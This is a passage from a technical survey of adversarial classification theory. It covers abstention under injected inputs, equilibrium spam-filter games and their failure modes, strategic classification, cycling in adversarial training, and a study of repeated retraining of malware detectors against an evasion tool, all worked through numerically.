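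The lower bound shows that the gap between known and unknown distributions is real. Suppose T = 10,000 and the rounds are divided into 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the inputs come at random from a new group of about 100, of which only one has a positive label. One block, chosen at random, contains the genuine inputs, and the attacker injects all the others. Nothing the learner sees in one block helps it in the next, and the blocks look alike, so an abstention has a 1% chance of falling on a genuine input. If the learner instead answers "negative", it has about a 1% chance of being wrong until the positive input has appeared, and in about 37% of blocks it never appears. Either choice adds an average of at least about 0.0037 per round to the learner's error, or 37 over all the rounds.

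Edelman and Goel's algorithm for the upper bounds tracks a numerical measure of its uncertainty given the past data. It gives a label only if an error would reduce this measure by at least a fixed amount, and otherwise it abstains. Each mistake therefore reduces the remaining uncertainty, which limits the number of mistakes. Edelman and Goel show separately that injected examples can make the learner abstain on only a small share of genuine inputs.

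The toy filter with two word counts falls under the linear case in the table. Earlier work showed that an attacker can make such a classifier err on a chosen input by adding correctly labelled examples, if the classifier cannot abstain. In the new model, the attacker may still need many injected inputs to cause one error, and the learner does well overall if it classifies those inputs correctly or abstains on them. An average error of T^(2/3)/T, or 1% for a million rounds, is still high for a spam filter, and the bound does not cover linear classifiers with more than two features.

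### Feedback from an adversary

In the injection model, the learner sees the true label even after it abstains. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, consider a language model that answers a question or says it doesn't know. The user marks an answer as right or wrong but doesn't supply the correct one. An adversary chooses the questions and their correct answers and can adapt them to everything that has happened so far, but can't see the learner's current random choice.

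The learner has a confidence score for each answer and picks a threshold at random from a finite set H. It answers if the score reaches the threshold. It aims to keep the share of its answers that are wrong at or below a chosen level α. The learner does not need to know how the questions arise, and the scores do not have to be accurate probabilities.

Lee and colleagues give each decision a loss that combines a penalty for abstaining with a penalty, weighted by λ, for exceeding the permitted error. The learner becomes more likely to choose thresholds that have had low losses. Feedback on one threshold also reveals the losses of others. If the learner answers a question with score 0.7, any threshold up to 0.7 would have led to the same answer and the same feedback. If it abstains on that question, any threshold above 0.7 would also have led it to abstain.

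This reduces the regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold. The bound on expected regret is proportional to √(T ln|H|), compared with √(T|H| ln|H|) when the learner updates only the threshold it used. For 10,000 questions and 100 thresholds, the values of these expressions are about 215 and 2,150.

Lee and colleagues then convert regret into a limit on wrong answers:

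wrong answers − α × answers given ≤ [answers given + (1 + λ) × regret]/λ.

The inequality follows from comparing the learner with a rule whose threshold is so high that it always abstains. With λ = √T, the excess of wrong answers grows no faster than about √T.

If the regret is 215 and the learner answers all 10,000 questions, the excess is at most about 317, or 3 percentage points above α. If it answers only 1,000, the limit is about 227, or 23 percentage points, so the guarantee is weak for a learner that rarely answers. A learner can also meet it without answering any questions. With λ = √T, abstaining on every question causes a regret of at most about √T compared with any threshold that keeps its errors at the permitted level, which is within the bound. Lee and colleagues report that their method still answered a competitive share of questions in experiments, but the guarantee doesn't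 cover this.

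## Where the equilibrium assumptions fail

The guarantees for injected inputs and adversarial feedback hold regardless of what the attacker wants or knows. An equilibrium strategy for the game that Brückner and colleagues define requires conditions that a provider can rarely verify, including simultaneous moves, full knowledge and rational players.

Brückner and Scheffer warned in 2011 that if the attacker departs from the equilibrium, both players may do arbitrarily badly. For example, a spammer who probes the filter before writing breaks the assumption that both players move simultaneously. In such cases, they wrote, a learner "may be ill-advised" to play the Nash strategy.

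If the attacker departs from equilibrium, the effect on the learner depends on the payoffs. In a zero-sum game, the learner's equilibrium strategy caps its expected loss whatever the attacker does. An attacker who plays badly can only help the learner, which at worst has been more cautious than necessary. In other games, the equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee such a cap. Suppose a spam filter ignores one disguise because using it would cost spammers more than they could earn. A sender who misjudges that cost, or who wants to do damage rather than make money, can use the disguise and get through every time.

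### Senders who do nothing

The equilibrium assumptions fail most simply when a sender never reacts to the filter. Brückner and colleagues measured how much worse Nash logistic regression does than ordinary logistic regression in that case, and how much better it does when senders rewrite their mail as the equilibrium predicts. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the probability of equilibrium play above which the Nash filter has the higher average F-measure.

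| Collection | Loss if senders do nothing | Gain if senders play the equilibrium | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.033 | 0.013 | 72% |
| Mailing lists | 0.003 | 0.018 | 14% |
| The researchers' own mail | 0.017 | 0.009 | 65% |
| TREC 2007 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 14% |

The learner should be fairly sure of its model of the senders before using the Nash filter on the provider's mail, but on the mailing lists even a modest suspicion that the model is right is enough to justify using the filter.

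The best reply is that the filter can work even if senders aren't perfectly rational. On real mail that arrived after the training mail, Nash logistic regression did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 of 80 test parts and worse in 5. Like the Nash SVM's results on the same mail, this supports the method but doesn't confirm its assumptions about how senders behave.

### Misjudged payoffs

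In the earlier example with two filters, the provider ran filter A with probability 0.375 and expected to lose 0.375. It believed that getting a message past A was worth 1 to the spammer and getting one past B was worth 0.6. Suppose getting past B is really worth 0.9. If the provider still runs A with probability 0.375, the spammer can earn 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.5625 by disguising messages for B. At the true equilibrium, the provider would run A with probability 0.9/1.9 and lose only 0.474.

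| True value of getting past B | Loss if the provider runs A with probability 0.375 | Loss at the true equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.231 |
| 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.5625 | 0.474 |

A provider that overestimates the value of getting past B still loses no more than the 0.375 it expected, although it could have done better, while one that underestimates that value loses more than the maximum it calculated. Even in a zero-sum game like this one, the cap on losses is only as reliable as the payoffs used to calculate it.

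Misjudging the cost of changing an input can do similar harm. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) considers a learner that must choose one classifier without observing how people respond. It proves that if the learner plans for a single cost function that is even slightly wrong, no useful guarantee holds for every possible dataset.

The danger is greatest for features that are easy to change. Suppose that moving a feature by δ lowers a person's payoff by √s·|δ| and approval raises it by 1, so people are willing to move the feature by up to 1/√s. If the learner thinks s is 0.04 and the true value is 0.01, that limit is 10 instead of 5. An equal error in a feature with s near 1 changes the limit by less than 2%. However, the theorem concerns the worst dataset, and a small error may do little harm on a particular dataset, as it would in the two-filter game.

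One remedy, proposed in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), is to choose the classifier whose largest loss over a set of plausible cost functions is smallest. The same approach works for the two filters. If the provider knows only that getting past B is worth between 0.3 and 0.9, it should run A with probability 0.474, which limits its loss to 0.474. If the true value is 0.6, it loses about 0.1 more than it would if it knew that value. The guarantee still fails if the true value is outside the range.

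A learner can be less cautious if it has some idea of how likely each possibility is. Roussillon and Loiseau apply this idea to several types of attacker. They also give an online method that learns from repeated encounters, and its regret bound doesn't grow with the number of possible inputs.

*Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (2018) drops the assumption that each side knows the other's payoffs. The learner assigns a probability to each change the attacker might make and uses these probabilities to weight the possible originals of a message. In the two-word example from the 2004 game, the corrected filter delivered plain "cheap" spam because it assumed that every spammer would add "meeting". If the learner instead expects 80% of them to add it, the plain message has a probability of 0.2 × 0.57 = 0.114 among spam and 0.05 among legitimate mail, so the filter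 blocks it. The disguised message has a probability of 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.57 = 0.486 among spam, so it is blocked too. The plain message gets through only if the learner is more than about 91% sure of the disguise.

### Who adapts faster

Stackelberg models usually treat a deployed filter as the leader's move. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) argues that the order of play depends on how quickly each side adapts. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers can tailor their mail to it, and the provider leads. If the provider retrains every few hours and spammers change their mail once a week, then for most of the week the filter has already adapted to their current mail. Spammers then do best by choosing mail whose effect on the retrained filter favours them, so they lead.

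Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, repeated play approaches the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. One side must adapt much more slowly than the other, and the people being classified must learn to do about as well in the long run as they would with the best fixed choice. A learner that can set its own pace can therefore choose which side leads.

Following can be better for the learner, and sometimes for both sides. In their regression example, everyone can raise a feature x by up to some limit and wants a high prediction. Take a version in which honest values of x have mean 0 and variance 1, the true outcome is x plus noise, and the limit is 2. The learner predicts θx. If everyone raises x by m, the learner's expected loss, leaving out the noise, is

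½(1 − θ)² + ½θ²m².

| Who leads | θ | Rise in x | Rise in the prediction | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| People | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the learner moves first, people raise x as far as they can, so the learner keeps θ small. When people move first, they know that the learner will respond to a rise of m in x by reducing θ to 1/(1 + m²). The prediction then rises by m/(1 + m²), which is largest at m = 1, so people raise x by only 1 and both sides gain.

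Mistakes about the order of play are not equally harmful to the learner. If it sets θ = 0.2 as a leader would and people raise x by only 1, the loss is 0.34, which is more than the 0.25 it could have had but less than the 0.40 it planned for. If it sets θ = 0.5, expecting restraint, and then stops retraining, people can raise x by 2 and the loss is 0.625.

Following is an advantage in this example only because the learner has no constant term. With one, it could subtract the common rise in x from every prediction, and its loss would be zero whichever side led. Zrnic and colleagues also studied logistic regression in which only people with the unfavourable label manipulate their features, so the rise is not common to everyone. They prove that neither side does worse when people lead. In simulations with a manipulation limit of 2, both sides did better when people led if 10% or 50% of the people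 had the favourable label. The order made no difference in the long run if 90% had that label, or if the limit was 1.

Knowing the filter also helps the attacker less if the attacker's information is false. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, model a defender that displays false weak points, for example by appearing to accept an attack while giving the attacker nothing of value. The attacker targets those points, where the defender has concentrated its limited resources, and the defender does at least as well as it would without deception. The result assumes that the attacker believes what it sees, but an attacker who can check whether an attack worked may not stay misled.

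### Many senders treated as one

Brückner and colleagues treat all senders as one player, which leaves out competition among them. Giving each message its own weight in that player's cost function allows for some differences between senders, but the single player still makes all the choices.

Zrnic and colleagues' model also treats everyone's behaviour as a single choice, and the benefit of letting people lead depends on this. In the regression example, people gain by limiting their move to 1 only if nearly everyone does. One person among thousands has almost no effect on θ, so each would do better by moving 2. If they all do, the learner's best θ returns to 0.2 and the gain disappears for both sides. In the paper's own example of people leading an algorithm, ride-hailing drivers coordinated by going offline together until the shortage pushed up fares, then came back.

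A guarantee can also fail when a model treats attackers with different abilities as if they were all average. In the earlier example with one feature, people's values were spread evenly between −2 and 2, and those at 0 or above were qualified. If everyone can raise their value by up to 1, an approval threshold of 1 gives no errors. Now suppose that half can raise it by up to 0.5 and half by up to 1.5, so the average is still 1. With the same threshold, 6.25% of people are approved without being qualified, and another 6.25% are qualified but can't reach the threshold. No other threshold reduces the total error rate below 12.5%.

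Roussillon and Loiseau model several types of attacker, which accounts for differences in aims and abilities but not for attackers copying one another. If one spammer finds a way past the filter and sells it to the rest, only that spammer may have to do work that the model counts for every sender.

### Changes that nobody could make

An equilibrium can also depend on changes that no real sender could make. When Brückner and colleagues use a kernel in their game, the attacker chooses a point in the feature space and must still find a message that maps to it. They call this the pre-image problem. Solving it can require non-convex optimization, and for real text, an exact match may not exist.

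Programs are harder still to alter, because changing one byte can stop a program from running. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) require that an altered malicious program still run and do what it did before. Their simulated attacker can only choose from a list of edits, such as appending harmless data, renaming a section of the file or blanking out certificate fields.

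In a zero-sum game, allowing the modeled attacker to make impossible changes only makes the learner too cautious, because removing moves from the attacker can never increase the learner's worst loss. In a game that is not zero-sum, it can also make the learner underestimate its loss. Suppose one disguise would give a spammer a gain of 3 and the provider a loss of 1, while another would give the spammer a gain of 2 and the provider a loss of 4. The model predicts the first disguise, so the provider prepares for a loss of 1. If no real email could contain the first disguise, the spammer uses the second and the provider loses 4.

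It is worse to leave out changes that attackers can make, such as replacing "money" with "cash", because this undermines the guarantee in either kind of game.

### Best responses that never settle

Even when every assumption about the attacker holds, training may fail to reach the equilibrium. A common procedure is to find the worst attack on the current classifier, retrain on the attacked data and repeat. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, show that this procedure can cycle without converging for a linear SVM with the ordinary hinge loss.

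In their game, the attacker can change each feature by up to ε. Each feature has mean μ in one class and −μ in the other, and features are independent within a class. A feature is non-robust if |μ| is at most ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label.

Suppose a feature has a mean of μ = 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by up to ε = 0.02. An SVM trained on unaltered data gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker responds by lowering the positive class's mean to −0.01 and raising the other's to 0.01, so the retrained SVM gives it a negative weight. The attacker then pushes the other way, which moves the positive class's mean to 0.03, and the next SVM gives it a positive weight again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never settle if there are enough non-robust features, the penalty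 on large weights is strong enough and ε is more than twice each non-robust feature's mean.

The game does have an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives non-robust features zero weight. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by μ, just enough to make it useless, rather than by the full ε. The smaller shift doesn't hurt the attacker because a feature with zero weight has no effect on the score. But an attacker who always makes the largest harmful change never makes this smaller shift.

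The remedy is to train the robust linear SVM directly, subtracting the effect of the worst attack, ε‖w‖₁, from the margin. This accounts for how the attack changes with w, so the learner can't gain by flipping the sign of a weight.

Balcan and colleagues compared the two procedures on artificial data with one robust feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 weak features with the values above. Alternating training was 100% accurate on unaltered data and 0% accurate under attack. The direct method was 70% accurate in both cases. For a provider that faced no attackers, the equilibrium would therefore lower accuracy by 30 percentage points.

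They also trained linear classifiers to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, allowing each pixel to change by 64/255 of the brightness range. After ten rounds with five gradient steps each, accuracy under attack was about 80% for the direct method and 20% for alternating training. With only one gradient step per round, the two did about equally well. Adding a second step lowered the accuracy of alternating training by about 10 percentage points, and adding a third brought the total drop to almost 20. The cycle is therefore mainly a problem for learners that respond fully to each attack. Many practical methods take small steps, so their failures may have other causes.

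### Maximising the wrong loss

The worst-case approach starts from a zero-sum game over errors. In training, however, the attacker maximises a surrogate, which is a substitute for the error count such as the hinge loss. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) object that the attacker can raise the surrogate without causing an error.

Their example uses the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can make one of two changes. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The losses are 2.21 and 0.71, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first change, even though the classifier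 still gets that input right and only the second change would cause an error.

Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives. The attacker maximises the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score, which is positive exactly when the classifier makes an error. The learner still minimises a surrogate loss on the attacked inputs. The attacker searches once for each wrong class, or nine times with ten classes. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, they report that their attack matched the strength of AutoAttack, a leading collection of attacks, and that networks trained against it were about as robust as those from standard methods. These networks also avoided robust overfitting, in which robustness on new data declines as training continues.

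The objection is weak for a two-class SVM whose inputs each have their own attack budget. The hinge loss depends only on y·f(x) and never falls as y·f(x) decreases. An attacker who lowers y·f(x) as far as possible therefore maximises the loss, and also causes an error if any permitted change can cause one.

It does apply when the attacker has one budget for the whole training set, as in the theorem that linked robustness to regularisation. In the example with three spam messages scoring −0.5, 0.5 and 3, using a budget of 1 on the first message raises the total hinge loss by 1.12 but causes no new error, because the filter already missed that message. Using it on the second raises the loss by the same amount and also gets that message past the filter, but an attacker who considers only the hinge loss has no reason to prefer it.

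Robey and colleagues also conclude that training against an attacker that maximises a surrogate loss guarantees no robustness, which is too strong if the attacker finds the true maximum. In that case, a small worst-case surrogate loss guarantees few errors, as a small worst-case hinge loss does. With many classes, though, this upper bound on errors may be too high to be useful. If the attacker only approximates the maximum, as is usual with neural networks, the calculated loss may be too low to serve as an upper bound.

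### Repeated rounds with malware

Jurečková and colleagues studied a longer sequence of attacks and responses. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to detect three malware families, Mokes, Strab and DCRat. For each family, they used 250 malicious and 250 harmless samples. The attacker was MAB-malware, a program that tries edits on a malicious file, learns which ones tend to work and removes the unnecessary ones.

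The experiment compared three detectors. The first was trained only on unaltered files. The second was retrained once, with files that had evaded the first added to its training data. The third was retrained in rounds. In each round, the attacker produced new files to evade the latest detector, which was then retrained on the original data plus the evasive files from all earlier rounds. Each final detector was tested against a new attack on files held back from training. The table shows the share of malicious files that evaded each detector.

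| Family | No retraining | One round | Repeated rounds | New evasive training files per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% | 130, 139, 5, 4 |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% | 155, 155, 155 |

One round of retraining was nearly enough for Mokes but barely helped with DCRat. The paper's text calls the DCRat result a slight increase in evasion, but its table shows a fall from 96% to 90%. For Strab, the number of new evasive files dropped to 25 in the third round and then rose to 99, so stopping after the third round would have been too early. Retraining did not reduce accuracy on unaltered files, and for Strab accuracy rose from 0.90 to 0.98.

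The percentages imply that each test used only about 50 malicious files. With so few, a true evasion rate of up to about 6% could still produce zero evasions. The 1.89% for Strab corresponds to one file out of 53, so the reported hundredfold increase in the attacker's effort, from an average of 31 queries to 3,118, would be based on that single file.

Keeping the old attacks may explain why these rounds settled while Balcan and colleagues' alternating training did not. In Balcan and colleagues' example, the weak feature has a mean of 0.01 in the unaltered data and −0.01 in the first attack, so the two would cancel out for a learner trained on both. But Jurečková and colleagues did not test a detector trained only on the latest attack, so their results can't separate the effect of keeping old attacks from that of extra rounds.

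The end point was described as an approximate Nash equilibrium because the evasion rate stopped changing. That shows only that one attack program, with its fixed list of edits, had run out of edits that worked. The same program produced the training and test attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how the detectors would fare against an attacker with different edits. All the rounds also took place before the final test, in which the detector stayed fixed. A real attacker could keep looking for new edits until the detector was next retrained.
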